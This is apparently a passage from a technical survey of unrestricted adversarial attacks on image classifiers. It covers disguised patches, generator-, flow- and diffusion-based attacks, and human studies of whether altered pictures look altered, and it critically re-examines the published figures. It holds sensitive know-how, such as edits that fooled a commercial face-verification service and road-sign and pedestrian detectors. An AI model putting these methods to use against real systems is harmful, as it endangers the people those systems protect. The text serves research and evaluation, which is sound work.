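Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the attack on a ResNet-50. With each version, they generated 250 patches that the network did not label as the target class when shown alone. Patches optimised directly over pixels were the weakest. As a control, they pasted in real photographs of the target class, shrunk to the same size, and the network's average confidence in the target was only 0.24%. So the successful patches weren't working just as small pictures of the target. They also printed the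 ten strongest of 100 disguised patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. Average confidence in the target was 31%, more than half the digital figure, but it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 points.

The disguise sometimes fails. One patch was meant to make the network predict "pufferfish". At full size, it looked like a crane (the bird) to the authors, and the network classified it as one too. But the patch also had some of a pufferfish's colours and pattern, which may dominate when the patch shrinks and the bird's finer details are lost.

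### From patches to copy-and-paste failures

Plausible explanations of why a patch works are easy to invent, so Casper and colleagues tested theirs by using the patches to predict failures that ordinary photographs would cause. They chose a source class and a target class, generated several patches, and looked for a motif that resembled a real object. They then pasted photographs of that object into pictures of the source class.

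The patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested pasting in a traffic light. The network classified one photograph as a bee with 55% confidence, but with a traffic light pasted in, it classified the image as a fly with 97% confidence. The patches for making it classify Indian elephants as African ones similarly suggested adding a blue object, and this worked too.

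This is much stronger evidence than the patches alone, because a person had to understand the mistake well enough to reproduce it with different pixels. That success would be hard to explain if the patches had worked through some hidden pattern and the circles were incidental. But the demonstration is selective. For most class pairs, Casper and colleagues allowed themselves ten candidate photographs to paste, and they display the six pictures out of 50 in which the classifier's confidence in the target class rose most. This shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are. They also designed these tests from patches made *without* the disguise terms, so the results support searching through a generator but aren't evidence for or against the disguise loss.

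Casper and colleagues also tried a simpler method, generating images that the network scored as fly-like as possible, with no bee involved. These images contained little that suggested a traffic light, and the equivalent images for African elephants had no more blue in them than those for Indian elephants. This is probably because a maximally fly-like image shows what the network associates with flies in general, while the patch shows what makes it classify a picture of a bee as a fly, which can be something neither animal has when the two classes are similar.

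Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept. A follow-up in 2022 automated the search for copy-and-paste failures, so a person no longer has to pick out the motifs. They also planned a stricter test, in which one person deliberately trains a flaw, known as a trojan, into a network and another tries to rediscover it with the tool's help. The tester knows every planted flaw and can count the ones missed, whereas nobody knows how many other odd associations the patches failed to reveal in the bee experiment. Casper and others published more rigorous tests of such tools in 2023.

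### Would a bystander notice?

All of these attacks depend on a claim about people, and the experiments mostly measure networks.

| Study | Supposed disguise | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues (2016) | Glasses | Nothing in the physical tests |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Graffiti or street art | Nothing |
| Duan and colleagues | Natural textures | Whether single images looked natural |
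| Zhong and colleagues | A shadow | Nothing |
| Fang and colleagues | Paint that suits the scene | Which of three edits matched or looked best |
| Casper and colleagues | Some other object | Nothing; the authors and other networks judged |

Eykholt and colleagues write that their stickers "hide in the human psyche", since people expect graffiti and ignore it. That is quite believable for a sign in a city, but it is still a guess about two particular patterns, one of which doesn't imitate lettering. They could easily have compared the stickers with real vandalism on signs. Fang and colleagues did ask raters in a second survey which edit looked most natural, but only among variants of their own method.

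Photographs also leave out whatever produced the change. In Zhong and colleagues' outdoor test, the shadow came from a piece of cardboard held up to the sun. A driver might ignore the shadow but wonder about the cardboard. Similarly, a guard might ignore garish glasses but become suspicious if the wearer puts them on just before reaching the camera.

*Adversarial camera stickers* argues that when an attacker alters an object, such as a sign, anyone who inspects it can see the change, and that the attacker has to alter every object separately. The paper instead puts a dotted sticker on the camera and leaves the objects untouched. The attacker then has to fool whoever looks after the camera rather than the people who pass the sign.

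## Searching inside a generative model

People write the rules for what warps, recolourings and stickers may change. An attacker can instead learn such a rule from data by training a generative model on a large collection of pictures. The model, or generator, is a neural network $g$ that turns a latent vector $z$, a list of numbers usually drawn at random, into a picture $g(z)$. A good generator produces a natural-looking picture for nearly every $z$, and the attacker searches for a $z$ whose picture the classifier gets wrong.

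An attacker with white-box access can run the same kind of gradient search through a generator instead of a warp or a colour change. Casper and colleagues used this method to find patches that contain recognisable objects. Other attacks generate or rebuild the whole picture. Most of these set no pixel budget because they rely on the generator to keep the result close to natural images, which some generators do better than others.

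### Three meanings of "flow"

Several of these attacks have "flow" in their names, and the word has three unrelated meanings in this field.

| Term | What it is | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flow field | A displacement for every pixel, as in stAdv | Where each pixel reads its value |
| Normalizing flow | An invertible network between latents and pictures | The latent vector |
| Flow matching | A learned velocity that carries noise to a picture | The velocity |

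A normalizing flow is a network $f$ that software can run in both directions, so every picture has exactly one latent vector. Its other useful property is a density that can be computed exactly:

$$p(x) = p(z)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right|^{-1}, \qquad x = f(z).$$

The determinant measures how much the network stretches space around $z$. If $f$ doubles a single number, it spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density halves.

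Flow matching trains a network on straight paths between noise and pictures. For a training picture $x$ and random noise $\epsilon$, the path is $x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon$, which is pure noise at $t=0$ and the picture at $t=1$. The velocity along this path is $x - \epsilon$, and the network $v(x_t, t)$ learns to predict it from only $x_t$ and $t$. To generate a new picture, software starts from noise and repeatedly adds $\Delta t \, v(x_t, t)$. The velocity is the rate at which each value in the picture rises or falls, not a movement of pixels across the picture as in a flow field.

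### A network that draws digits on request

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a discriminator, which learns to tell the generator's pictures from real ones while the generator learns to fool it. Song and colleagues, whose definition of unrestricted adversarial examples has no starting image, used a GAN whose generator also takes a class label. Asked for a 7, it should draw a handwritten 7. Their GAN also contains an auxiliary classifier $c$, separate from the classifier $f$ under attack. To get a picture of class $y$ that $f$ labels $t$, they start from a random latent vector $z^0$ with $m$ entries and minimise

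$$-\log f(t \mid g(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_i \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\, 0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid g(z,y)).$$

The loss on the left falls as $f$ becomes more confident in the wrong label. The sum in the middle penalizes every latent entry that moves more than $\varepsilon$ from its starting value. It is there because searches from different starting points might otherwise all end at the same picture, not to keep the change small. The term on the right keeps the auxiliary classifier $c$ confident in the label $y$. This helps only if $c$ and $f$ make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assumed but did not prove.

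Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers that came with certificates, which are proofs that no pixel change up to a given size can alter the label of certain images. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the certificates guaranteed that an attacker could succeed on at most 35.0% of images against one classifier and 5.8% against the other. For each digit, they generated 1,000 pictures that the classifier under attack got wrong, then asked online workers what the pictures showed. The workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the pictures for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second.

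These percentages measure how often the generator produced the requested digit. They aren't success rates against the classifiers, because the sample included only pictures that had already fooled their classifier. They also don't reflect how many searches failed or how long the successful ones took, which may be why two classifiers with such different certificates scored almost the same.

The generator was least reliable with 1s. Workers recognised only 48.3% and 57.3% of them, compared with over 96% of the 8s. Workers gave the right label to 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits under the same procedure, so carelessness can't explain the gap. In roughly half of the supposed attacks with a 1, the image had no correct label, or its correct label was another digit.

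One reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper thought the pictures looked clearly distorted. Another objected that the designers of these defences had promised resistance only to small changes, and that training on the generated pictures would have been a more natural defence. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that such training works quickly. Song and colleagues' GAN stays fixed once the attack begins, so a classifier can learn to label everything in the region the search covers. The 2019 attack instead keeps training the generator against the classifier, and the same defence did not stop it. It succeeded 80% of the time and needed only one pass through the generator for each new picture.

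### Editing one attribute of a face

A GAN can also edit an existing photograph, which gives the attacker a starting image whose correct label is known. In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) attacked face verification. A face verification network turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts two photographs as the same person if their lists are close enough. The goal was to edit a photograph of one person until the network accepted it as someone else. The researchers used StarGAN, which changes a chosen attribute of a face, and picked 17 attributes, mostly hair colours and expressions, that don't change a person's identity.

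The editor has an encoder, which turns the photograph into a grid of features, and a decoder, which turns the features back into a picture. Qiu and colleagues encode the photograph $x$ twice, once with its own attributes $c$ and once with the new ones $c'$, and blend the results:

$$x' = g_{\text{dec}}\big(\beta \odot g_{\text{enc}}(x, c) + (1-\beta) \odot g_{\text{enc}}(x, c')\big).$$

Each feature has its own weight in $\beta$, between 0 and 1, which the attacker chooses by gradient descent. A smoothness penalty keeps neighbouring weights similar. The loss stops falling once the two faces are close enough to pass as the same person.

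They also tried using a single weight to blend the two sets of attributes, from black hair to blonde, for example, but this was much less effective. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from the separate weights, which can create patterns that neither version of the face contains. "Dyed hair" describes the result only loosely, and someone who really dyed their hair would not reproduce it.

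The edited faces still transferred well. Qiu and colleagues fooled a commercial face-verification service with 67.7% of them, without any trial queries. They also applied the method to street scenes, where inserting an object beside a pedestrian made a network miss the pedestrian.

A GAN usually cannot reproduce a photograph exactly. If the rebuilt face differs from the original, some of the verification network's errors may come from the rebuilding. Qiu and colleagues reduce this problem by first adjusting the editor's input until its output matches the original photograph.

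### A normalizing flow inside a norm ball

An invertible network avoids the rebuilding error altogether, because running $f$ backwards and then forwards returns the same picture. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, used this for a black-box attack in which the attacker sees only the classifier's output probabilities. They convert the photograph to its latent vector and place a bell-shaped cloud of candidates around it, with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$. Each round draws 20 candidates, turns them into pictures and asks the classifier for its outputs. The centre then moves according to

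$$\nabla_\mu J = \mathbb{E}\left[L(x')\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

Here $L$ is a version of Carlini and Wagner's loss, so low values are good for the attacker. Dolatabadi and colleagues first rescale the losses in each round to have a mean of zero, so the update moves the centre away from candidates with above-average losses and towards those with below-average losses. This evolution strategy needs no gradient from the classifier or the generator.

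AdvFlow still limits pixel changes, because the software clips each candidate to within 8/255 of the original after the network generates it. It is therefore a norm-ball attack that uses a generative model to choose its noise, and its results can be compared with those of other black-box pixel attacks. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries per picture. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, and its average query counts cover only the pictures on which every attack succeeded. NATTACK uses the same kind of search without the normalizing flow.

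| Network | NATTACK success | AdvFlow success | NATTACK queries | AdvFlow queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99.4% | 238 | 949 |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 36.9–39.0% | 40.2–41.2% | 875–973 | 422–437 |

The generator made the attack four times slower against the ordinary network but about twice as fast against the defended ones. Ordinary networks are easy to fool with unstructured noise, so restricting the search to natural-looking changes mostly slows it down. Defended networks resist such noise, so a search that starts with more structured changes wastes fewer attempts. But the success rate rose by only two to four points.

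AdvFlow's changes are also harder to detect than NATTACK's. One detector identified NATTACK's CIFAR-10 images with 95.6% accuracy, but AdvFlow's with only 62.2%. When Dolatabadi and colleagues replaced the trained network with a randomly initialised one, the detector's accuracy rose to 97.5%, so AdvFlow's ability to avoid detection depends on what the network learned from real pictures. The advantage was much smaller on SVHN, where one of three detectors did slightly better against AdvFlow than against NATTACK.

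### One guided denoising step

Most recent attacks use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, software adds noise to a real picture and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little in each of $T$ steps, counting down to zero. An attacker can push the picture towards a wrong label during each step. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, give the general form of such a step. With the random draw written out, it is

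$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t) + \frac{c}{T}\,\Sigma(x_t)\,g_t + \Sigma(x_t)^{1/2}\,\xi, \qquad g_t = -\nabla L(\hat{x}_0, y').$$

- $x_t$ is the noisy picture before the step, and $x_{t-1}$ is the slightly cleaner one after it.
- $\mu(x_t)$ is where the diffusion model alone would put the picture on average.
- $\xi$ is fresh random noise, and $\Sigma(x_t)$ is its variance.
- $g_t$ is the direction that lowers the classifier's loss for the wrong class $y'$.
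- $c$ sets the strength of the attack, and dividing by $T$ spreads it over all the steps.

The classifier learned from clean pictures and would do badly on a half-noised one. The loss therefore uses $\hat{x}_0$, an estimate of the finished picture made by subtracting all the predicted noise at once and rescaling. The gradient runs back through this estimate to the noisy picture.

Without the attack, the next picture follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. The attacker multiplies this curve by $e^{-cL/T}$, which gives more weight to pictures that the classifier assigns to $y'$. If the loss is nearly linear across the curve, the product is another bell curve of the same width, with its centre shifted by $\frac{c}{T}\Sigma g_t$, which is why the variance appears in front of $g_t$. Suppose that the mean for one value is 0.50, the standard deviation is 0.02 and $\frac{c}{T}g_t$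 is 10. The variance is 0.0004, so the mean shifts by 0.004, a fifth of the standard deviation, to 0.504. The shift grows with the uncertainty in the model's prediction and vanishes when the variance is zero.

In ordinary image generation, the same step is called classifier guidance and uses a classifier to steer the picture towards the class the user wants. The attacker steers it towards a wrong class, while the prompt still names the right one.

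An attacker can also optimise the starting latent. Some samplers add no fresh noise, so the starting latent determines the finished picture, and backpropagation can run through the whole chain of steps. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, point out that this takes a lot of computation and that the search may fool the generator instead of the classifier. For example, if the attacker asks for a cat but the generator draws a dog, the search would count the classifier's label "dog" as a success, even though it is correct.

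### Pictures made from a written instruction

Hu and colleagues generate pictures from prompts such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe", without starting from a photograph. At each denoising step, their method takes up to four long jumps to get a rough preview of the finished picture and uses that preview to compute the attack's gradient. It then goes back and takes a normal step. In one comparison, which used a transformer as the surrogate (the network on which the attacker computes gradients), the previews raised the attack's success rate from 43.3% to 60.1% and the time per picture from 4.5 to 7.9 seconds.

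Their way of counting successes is useful well beyond their own attack. For each attacked picture, they generate a twin from the same starting noise without the attack, and they cap the distance between the two denoising paths. The relative success rate includes only pictures whose twins the classifier labels correctly, and it is the share of those whose attacked versions the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 twins correctly but mislabels the attacked versions of 48 of those 80. The relative success rate is 60%. If the classifier also mislabels the attacked versions of the other 20 twins, a simple error rate would be 68%.

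Hu and colleagues made six pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested six classifiers. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their attack had an average relative success rate of 62.0%, compared with 47.4% for the best of four other attacks. The average appears to include the surrogate, which would make the attack look more transferable than it is.

The six classifiers labelled only 15.1% of the attacked pictures correctly. Let $A$ be the share of twins that they labelled correctly before the attack. The relative success rate implies that 38% of those stayed correct after it, which is $0.38A$ of all the pictures. This share cannot exceed 15.1%, so $A$ is at most about 40%. The limit is approximate because the figures are averages over the classifiers, but most of the twins must have been misclassified without any attack. Reporting only the 84.9% error rate would therefore attribute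 many of the generator's failures to the attack.

Part of the trouble is that some ImageNet classes differ only slightly, so a prompt for a great white shark can easily produce something that looks like a tiger shark. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a second test that counted a classifier's label as wrong only if it fell outside a broader category. By the same calculation, the classifiers got at most about 68% of the twins right in that test, and the relative success rate fell to 47.9%.

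The problem is starker in their experiments with three-dimensional objects. A ResNet-50 recognised only 21.5% of the objects before the attack and 2.8% after it. The relative success rate was 92.2%, but that counts only the fifth of the objects that the network recognised before the attack.

### Changing the velocity

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFM*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR, apply the attack to flow matching. At time $t$, they follow the current velocity straight to the end of the path, which gives an estimate of the finished picture:

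$$\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v(x_t,t).$$

PGD finds a small change $\delta$ to this estimate that raises the classifier's loss. To arrive at $\hat{x}_1 + \delta$ instead of $\hat{x}_1$, the picture needs an extra velocity of $\delta/(1-t)$. The next step is then

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t\, v(x_t,t) + \frac{\Delta t}{1-t}\,\delta.$$

With steps of 0.1, the sampler adds a quarter of $\delta$ to the image at $t = 0.6$ and all of it in the last step. Flow matching adds no new noise between steps that could erase earlier changes. A "lookahead" version chooses $\delta$ using the average of the loss on the current estimate and the loss on the estimate after the next step.

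The supplement to *AdvFM* also offers proofs that the method should transfer better than diffusion attacks, but two of them rely on contradictory assumptions. The proof that each step has a larger effect assumes that $\Delta t$ is greater than $1-t$, which would carry the picture past the end of its path, while the proof that lookahead reduces noise in the gradient assumes the opposite. The measured results don't depend on either proof.

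On CIFAR-10, AdvFM examples made on one of four surrogate networks fooled seven other networks an average of 49.6% to 59.8% of the time, depending on the surrogate. The best competing attack for each surrogate averaged 44.1% to 51.8%. On the face collection CelebA, AdvFM averaged 59.9% to 73.6%. On ImageNet, it averaged 64.9% to 72.1%, according to a summary on the website Paper Notes, though a diffusion attack called APA did slightly better with one surrogate, a vision transformer.

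AdvFM's changes are small for an attack with no overall pixel budget. On an ordinary ResNet-34, the reported signal-to-noise ratio corresponds to a typical change of about 3.4 levels out of 255. With white-box access, AdvFM also fooled four adversarially trained networks 85.5% to 98.9% of the time, while none of five other attacks exceeded 62%. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept nearly half its accuracy against changes of 8/255, so a success rate of 98.9% against a network of the same kind almost certainly required larger changes. Liu and colleagues measured picture quality only on the ordinary network, so the size of those changes is unknown.

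### Querying the classifier at every step

Chen and colleagues' own attack brings black-box queries into diffusion. They start from a photograph and use Stable Diffusion, a model that works on a compressed version of the picture, also called a latent. They first run the last five of its 20 denoising steps backwards, which partly dissolves the photograph into noise, and then denoise it again. Before the first step and after each one, they test small random changes $u_k$ to the latent. The software decodes each candidate into a picture, and the classifier returns its probabilities. With $S$ for the log-probability of the leading wrong class, the estimated gradient is

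$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big(S(x + \eta u_k) - S(x)\big)\,u_k.$$

The vector $\hat{g}$ combines the changes that raise $S$ with the reverse of those that lower it. Each latent value then moves up or down according to the sign of the matching entry of $\hat{g}$.

The attack has six such rounds, each with 60 or 120 queries. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers from 89.4% to 21.3% with up to 360 queries per picture, and to 12.1% with up to 720. The strongest transfer attack, a version of APA, reduced average accuracy to 17.7%. It made no queries to its target, so the comparison is between attackers with different access to the target.

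Chen and colleagues judge picture quality mainly by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of two collections of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. Their attack scored 59.6, compared with 72.0 for APA and 57.8 for the unaltered photographs. FID describes the collection as a whole, so it would not reveal a few pictures whose subject had changed.

They also tried steering the denoising towards the classifier's second choice. A diffusion model can predict the noise with or without a prompt, and the difference between the two predictions points towards pictures that fit the prompt. Adding this difference for the runner-up class takes one extra query per step. This steering cut accuracy from 12.1% to 6.1%, but it raised the FID to 67.4 and can introduce features of the wrong class. Some of the extra successes may therefore be pictures that really have become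 ambiguous, and we can't tell from the automatic quality scores.

In a separate experiment, two classifiers kept 85.2% and 88.8% accuracy with steering towards the runner-up but no changes to the latent. Dissolving and redrawing the photographs therefore caused few errors by itself, unlike generating pictures from prompts in Hu and colleagues' tests.

Another comparison tested an older attack that uses only the classifier's labels and moves along the decision boundary towards the original photograph. It reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.9% with 360 queries, but only to 45.2% with 7,200. The longer search ended so close to the boundary that many pictures returned to their correct label when they were rounded to 8-bit files. A tester should therefore save and reload every picture before counting it as a success.

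### Comparing the results

The four newer attacks cannot be ranked directly from their reported figures. The table uses LPIPS, a distance between two pictures based on a neural network's features, where zero means identical. Chen and colleagues report accuracy, which gives only a lower bound on their attack's success rate. If a classifier labels 89.4% of pictures correctly before the attack and 12.1% after it, the attack must have made it mislabel at least 86% of the pictures it had labelled correctly.

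| Attack | Pictures | Queries to the target | Success | Closeness to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 949 on average | 99.4% | Within 8/255 |
| Hu and colleagues | Generated, ImageNet classes | None | 62.0% | LPIPS 0.031 |
| Liu and colleagues, ResNet-34 surrogate | CIFAR-10 | None | 57.5% | LPIPS 0.0019 |
| Chen and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | Up to 720 | At least 86% | LPIPS 0.107 |

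Queries clearly help, since the attacker can see whether each change is working on the actual target. Little else in the table is comparable. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, while many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar to each other. Hu and colleagues measure closeness to a generated counterpart rather than a photograph. In Chen and colleagues' attack, much of the distance probably comes from redrawing the image, because their weakest variant, which left accuracy at nearly 80%, still changed the pictures by roughly 15 levels per value, compared with about 17 for the strong version in the table.

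### A set without an exact edge

Anyone can check whether a picture lies in a norm ball by subtracting the original and measuring the difference. No similar check exists for whether a generator could have produced a picture. The set of pictures it can produce depends on its training data and weights, the prompt, the number of denoising steps and where the search begins. Two testers with different generators are searching different sets, even if both call their attacks unrestricted.

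The set also contains pictures that no longer show the right class, such as many of Song and colleagues' 1s, and leaves out real pictures that the generator never learned to produce. A failed search is even weaker evidence of robustness than usual, because the generator may be unable to produce the pictures that would fool the classifier.

Limits on the latent give only loose control over what changes in the picture. Chen and colleagues let each latent value move by up to 0.1 in each of six rounds, but set no limit on the total change to the pixels. Hu and colleagues cap the distance between two denoising paths. These limits make an attack easier to repeat, but the same latent distance may alter a texture in one picture and the subject in another. None of these papers checks its set of allowed changes against real altered pictures, as Wong and Kolter did with their learned perturbation sets.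 AdvFlow's set has an exact edge only because the attack clips its pictures to the norm ball.

To compare classifiers fairly, a tester can at least use the same generator, prompts, starting noise, number of steps and search method for each one. Testing an unattacked version of each picture shows how many errors come from the generator, provided somebody checks that this version matches the prompt. The attacked picture needs its own check, because it may no longer show a canoe even if the unattacked version plainly does.

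## Checking with people that the right answer has not changed

An attack program counts a success whenever the classifier's label differs from the original label, but this is an error only if the original label still fits the picture. Testers usually assume it does when the change stays inside a small norm ball. Without that limit, the attack can change the correct answer, as with the recoloured tomato, so people need to look at the pictures to determine how many of the successes are real errors.

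Suppose an attack succeeds on all 100 pictures in a test. The tester shows the altered pictures to people, who keep the original label for 70 and give a new one to 30. The valid success rate is then 70%. If the 100 pictures are a random sample from thousands, the margin of error is about nine points either way.

On the other 30 pictures, the classifier was right if it gave the same new label as the people. If it gave a third label, it made an error, but that error counts only under rules that don't use a starting image, such as Song and colleagues'. These pictures also don't show that the classifier is robust. The search ended at an invalid picture and may have missed a valid one nearby, so a better attack might exceed 70%.

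### Three different questions

People can answer three questions about an altered picture, and each tests a different rule for the attacker.

| Question | Rule it tests | Guessing gives | Combining the answers | Attention check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the picture? | Content-preserving or content-constrained | One in the number of options | Majority of three to five people, or a stricter share | Unaltered pictures with known labels |
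| Does it look altered? | Non-suspicious | 50% for yes or no, if half are altered | Mean rating, compared with unaltered pictures | Ruined pictures, or pictures containing an instruction |
| Which of these two is real? | Indistinguishable, roughly | 50% | Share of all choices | Pairs with an obvious edit |

People can label a picture correctly and still notice that it has been changed. Anyone would call the sparrow with the green line a bird, but they would also see that someone had drawn on it. Asking people to pick the real picture from a pair is only a rough test of the indistinguishable rule, because they can see a difference without knowing which picture is real, as the two stAdv studies suggest.

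The tester should not hint at the answer when asking people what a picture shows. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) studies an attack that uses a second element of the picture, the carrier, to preserve the main subject. Three people labelled each of 5,400 attacked images without knowing the expected answer. They chose from four options in random order: the original subject, the attacker's target class and two unrelated classes. They picked the original subject 99.74% to 99.93% of the time, depending on the condition, compared with 25% for guessing. This is strong evidence that the subject remained recognizable, although picking from four options is easier than naming an object unaided.

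Checking people's answers on altered pictures requires a baseline from unaltered ones. For a later revision of Kang and colleagues' *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, four people labelled each ImageNet picture or called it too corrupted to label, and the majority answer counted. They labelled 95.4% of unaltered pictures correctly and about 91% of pictures from eight attacks. The attacks therefore lowered accuracy by about four points, rather than the nine that the second figure alone would suggest. The drop was much larger for one attack, Glitch, where people labelled 80.2% of pictures correctly and called 16% too corrupted.

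Some studies also show participants the original image. For *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, five people compared two images and voted on whether they showed the "same item". They were asked to accept extra or missing accessories but not a badly distorted shape. This comparison suits an attack that must preserve one particular object. It is a weaker check on the label, because people may accept a shape as the same item when they see it next to the original, even if nobody could name it when shown alone.

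### SCOOTER: do the pictures look altered?

Fazlija and colleagues ran the most careful study of whether altered pictures look altered, with 346 participants and six attacks. They recruited people online and paid them about £9 an hour for an 18-minute task. Everyone first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Someone guessing would pass the pairs test 11% of the time.

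Each participant then rated 50 real photographs and 50 pictures from one attack, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The set also included six attention checks, of which three were badly corrupted pictures and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more was excluded. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 remained. Many of those who failed the colour test had never chosen the option "I don't see a digit", which suggests carelessness more than colour blindness.

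To choose a sample size, Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 people from each of the first three experiments. The mean rating of real photographs varied little between groups, with a standard deviation of at most 0.036, so they chose 50 people per attack. The most variable experiment had group means between 0.75 and 1.11, all within about 0.2 of its overall mean, so they treated a difference of up to 0.2 as no difference.

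This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, groups of 50 drawn from 61 or 74 people contain mostly the same people, and the averages of fresh groups would vary roughly twice as much. Second, the margin of 0.2 reflects how much averages fluctuate, not how large a difference would make a guard suspicious. Neither weakness affects the main result, because the measured differences were so large.

They analysed the ratings with an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the two means differ by less than 0.2 in either direction. None of the six attacks passed. An ordinary significance test checks for a difference instead, so a study with too few people might find none and make a noticeable attack seem invisible.

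The table gives their results. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on pixel changes of up to 4/255. Natural Color Fool recolours regions of a picture using colours from other photographs. The last three attacks in the table use diffusion models.

| Attack | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered | Share of altered rated "modified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
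| Hosseini and Poovendran | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | At least 53% |
| Bhattad and colleagues (colour) | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | At least 83% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | At least 84% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | At least 69% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | At least 25% |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | At least 57% |

The last column follows from the means. If a share $s$ of the ratings is 0 or higher, the mean cannot be below $-2(1-s)$. With a mean of −1.69, at most 16% of the ratings can be 0 or higher, so people must have rated the picture "probably" or "definitely" modified at least 84% of the time. The true shares of "modified" ratings are probably higher than these minimums.

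AdvPP was the hardest to spot, but it rarely fooled the classifier. It also made people doubt the real photographs, whose mean rating fell to 0.59. The baseline rating for real photographs therefore has to come from the same session as the altered pictures.

Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack looks much worse in these results than in their own study, in which people preferred the recoloured picture 47% of the time. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the attacks had to make larger changes because the classifier was robust. Their participants also knew to look for edits, and half the pictures had been edited, so they surely noticed more than someone who expects no tampering would.

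They didn't ask what the pictures showed, although their own definition requires the label to stay the same. This matters most for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. Some of ACA's 42.8% may therefore be images whose subject changed, not classifier errors.

### Replacing people with automatic measures

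A study like this costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, which rated each picture on the same scale for about $5 per attack. It correctly identified 96% of the real photographs as real, and 89% to 95% of the pictures from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack as modified. But it caught only 61% of ACA's pictures and 29% of AdvPP's, which it rated as slightly more likely real than modified. GPT-4o can therefore screen out obvious attacks, but its rating of a picture as real is weak evidence that the picture is unmodified, though newer models may do better.

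Fazlija and colleagues also compared the ratings with the Fréchet distance, the calculation behind FID, using features from a newer network. Natural Color Fool got the best score (147), although people rated its pictures as the most obviously modified. AdvPP got the worst (1,865). They conclude that such measures can't replace human ratings.

However, differences in the number of pictures probably explain much of this reversal, because a small collection inflates the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Natural Color Fool had about 2,700 successful pictures and AdvPP had 241. With one exception, the distance rose as the number of pictures fell. Testers who compare FID scores should use the same number of pictures from each attack.

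LPIPS avoids that problem because it compares each picture with its own original. Fazlija and colleagues tested it and 14 similar measures using a rank correlation, where 1 means a measure ranks pictures exactly as people do and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The most consistent measure, TOPIQ, reached 0.46 on the hue shifts and 0.27 on DiffAttack. On the other four attacks, none of the 15 measures exceeded 0.17.

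The correlations are also weak partly because the ratings are noisy. Natural Color Fool's rated pictures had fewer than two ratings each on average, so even a perfect measure would have correlated poorly with them. But AdvPP's pictures had about ten each, and the best correlation was still only 0.10. LPIPS can help keep a search close to the original, but the evidence doesn't support using it to decide which pictures look real.

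### Scoring by machine and by people in the 2021 contest

The 2021 contest on ImageNet used both methods. In its first two stages, according to *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, a program calculated

$$100 \times A \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{\min(\mathrm{FID},\,200)}{200}} \times \sqrt{1 - 2(\ell - 0.2)},$$

where $A$ is the attack's success rate and $\ell$ is the LPIPS distance, limited to between 0.2 and 0.7. An attack with an 80% success rate, an FID of 50 and an LPIPS of 0.3 would score 62. The organisers included LPIPS to stop contestants from submitting unrelated pictures found online. But nothing in the formula checks whether the correct label has changed.

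In the final stage, five people compared each successful picture with its original. They set the score for meaning by majority vote. Each picture that passed earned its average quality rating divided by five, so 5,000 pictures could earn at most 5,000 points. The organisers' description lists 1 as the best quality, but the formula gives more points for higher ratings, so the judges presumably treated 5 as the best.

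Of the five teams that finished on top, GoodAdv had the fourth-best machine score in the second stage but came second in the final, with 2,114 points to the winner's 2,210. It probably rose because it fooled the classifier more often, though the organisers credit the good visual quality of its pictures. The winning team reports an average quality of 2.85 for its own pictures and 2.3 for GoodAdv's. Dividing the final scores by these averages implies that the winner fooled the classifier on about 78% of the pictures and GoodAdv on about 92%. The change in ranking is therefore weak evidence that people and automatic measures disagree.

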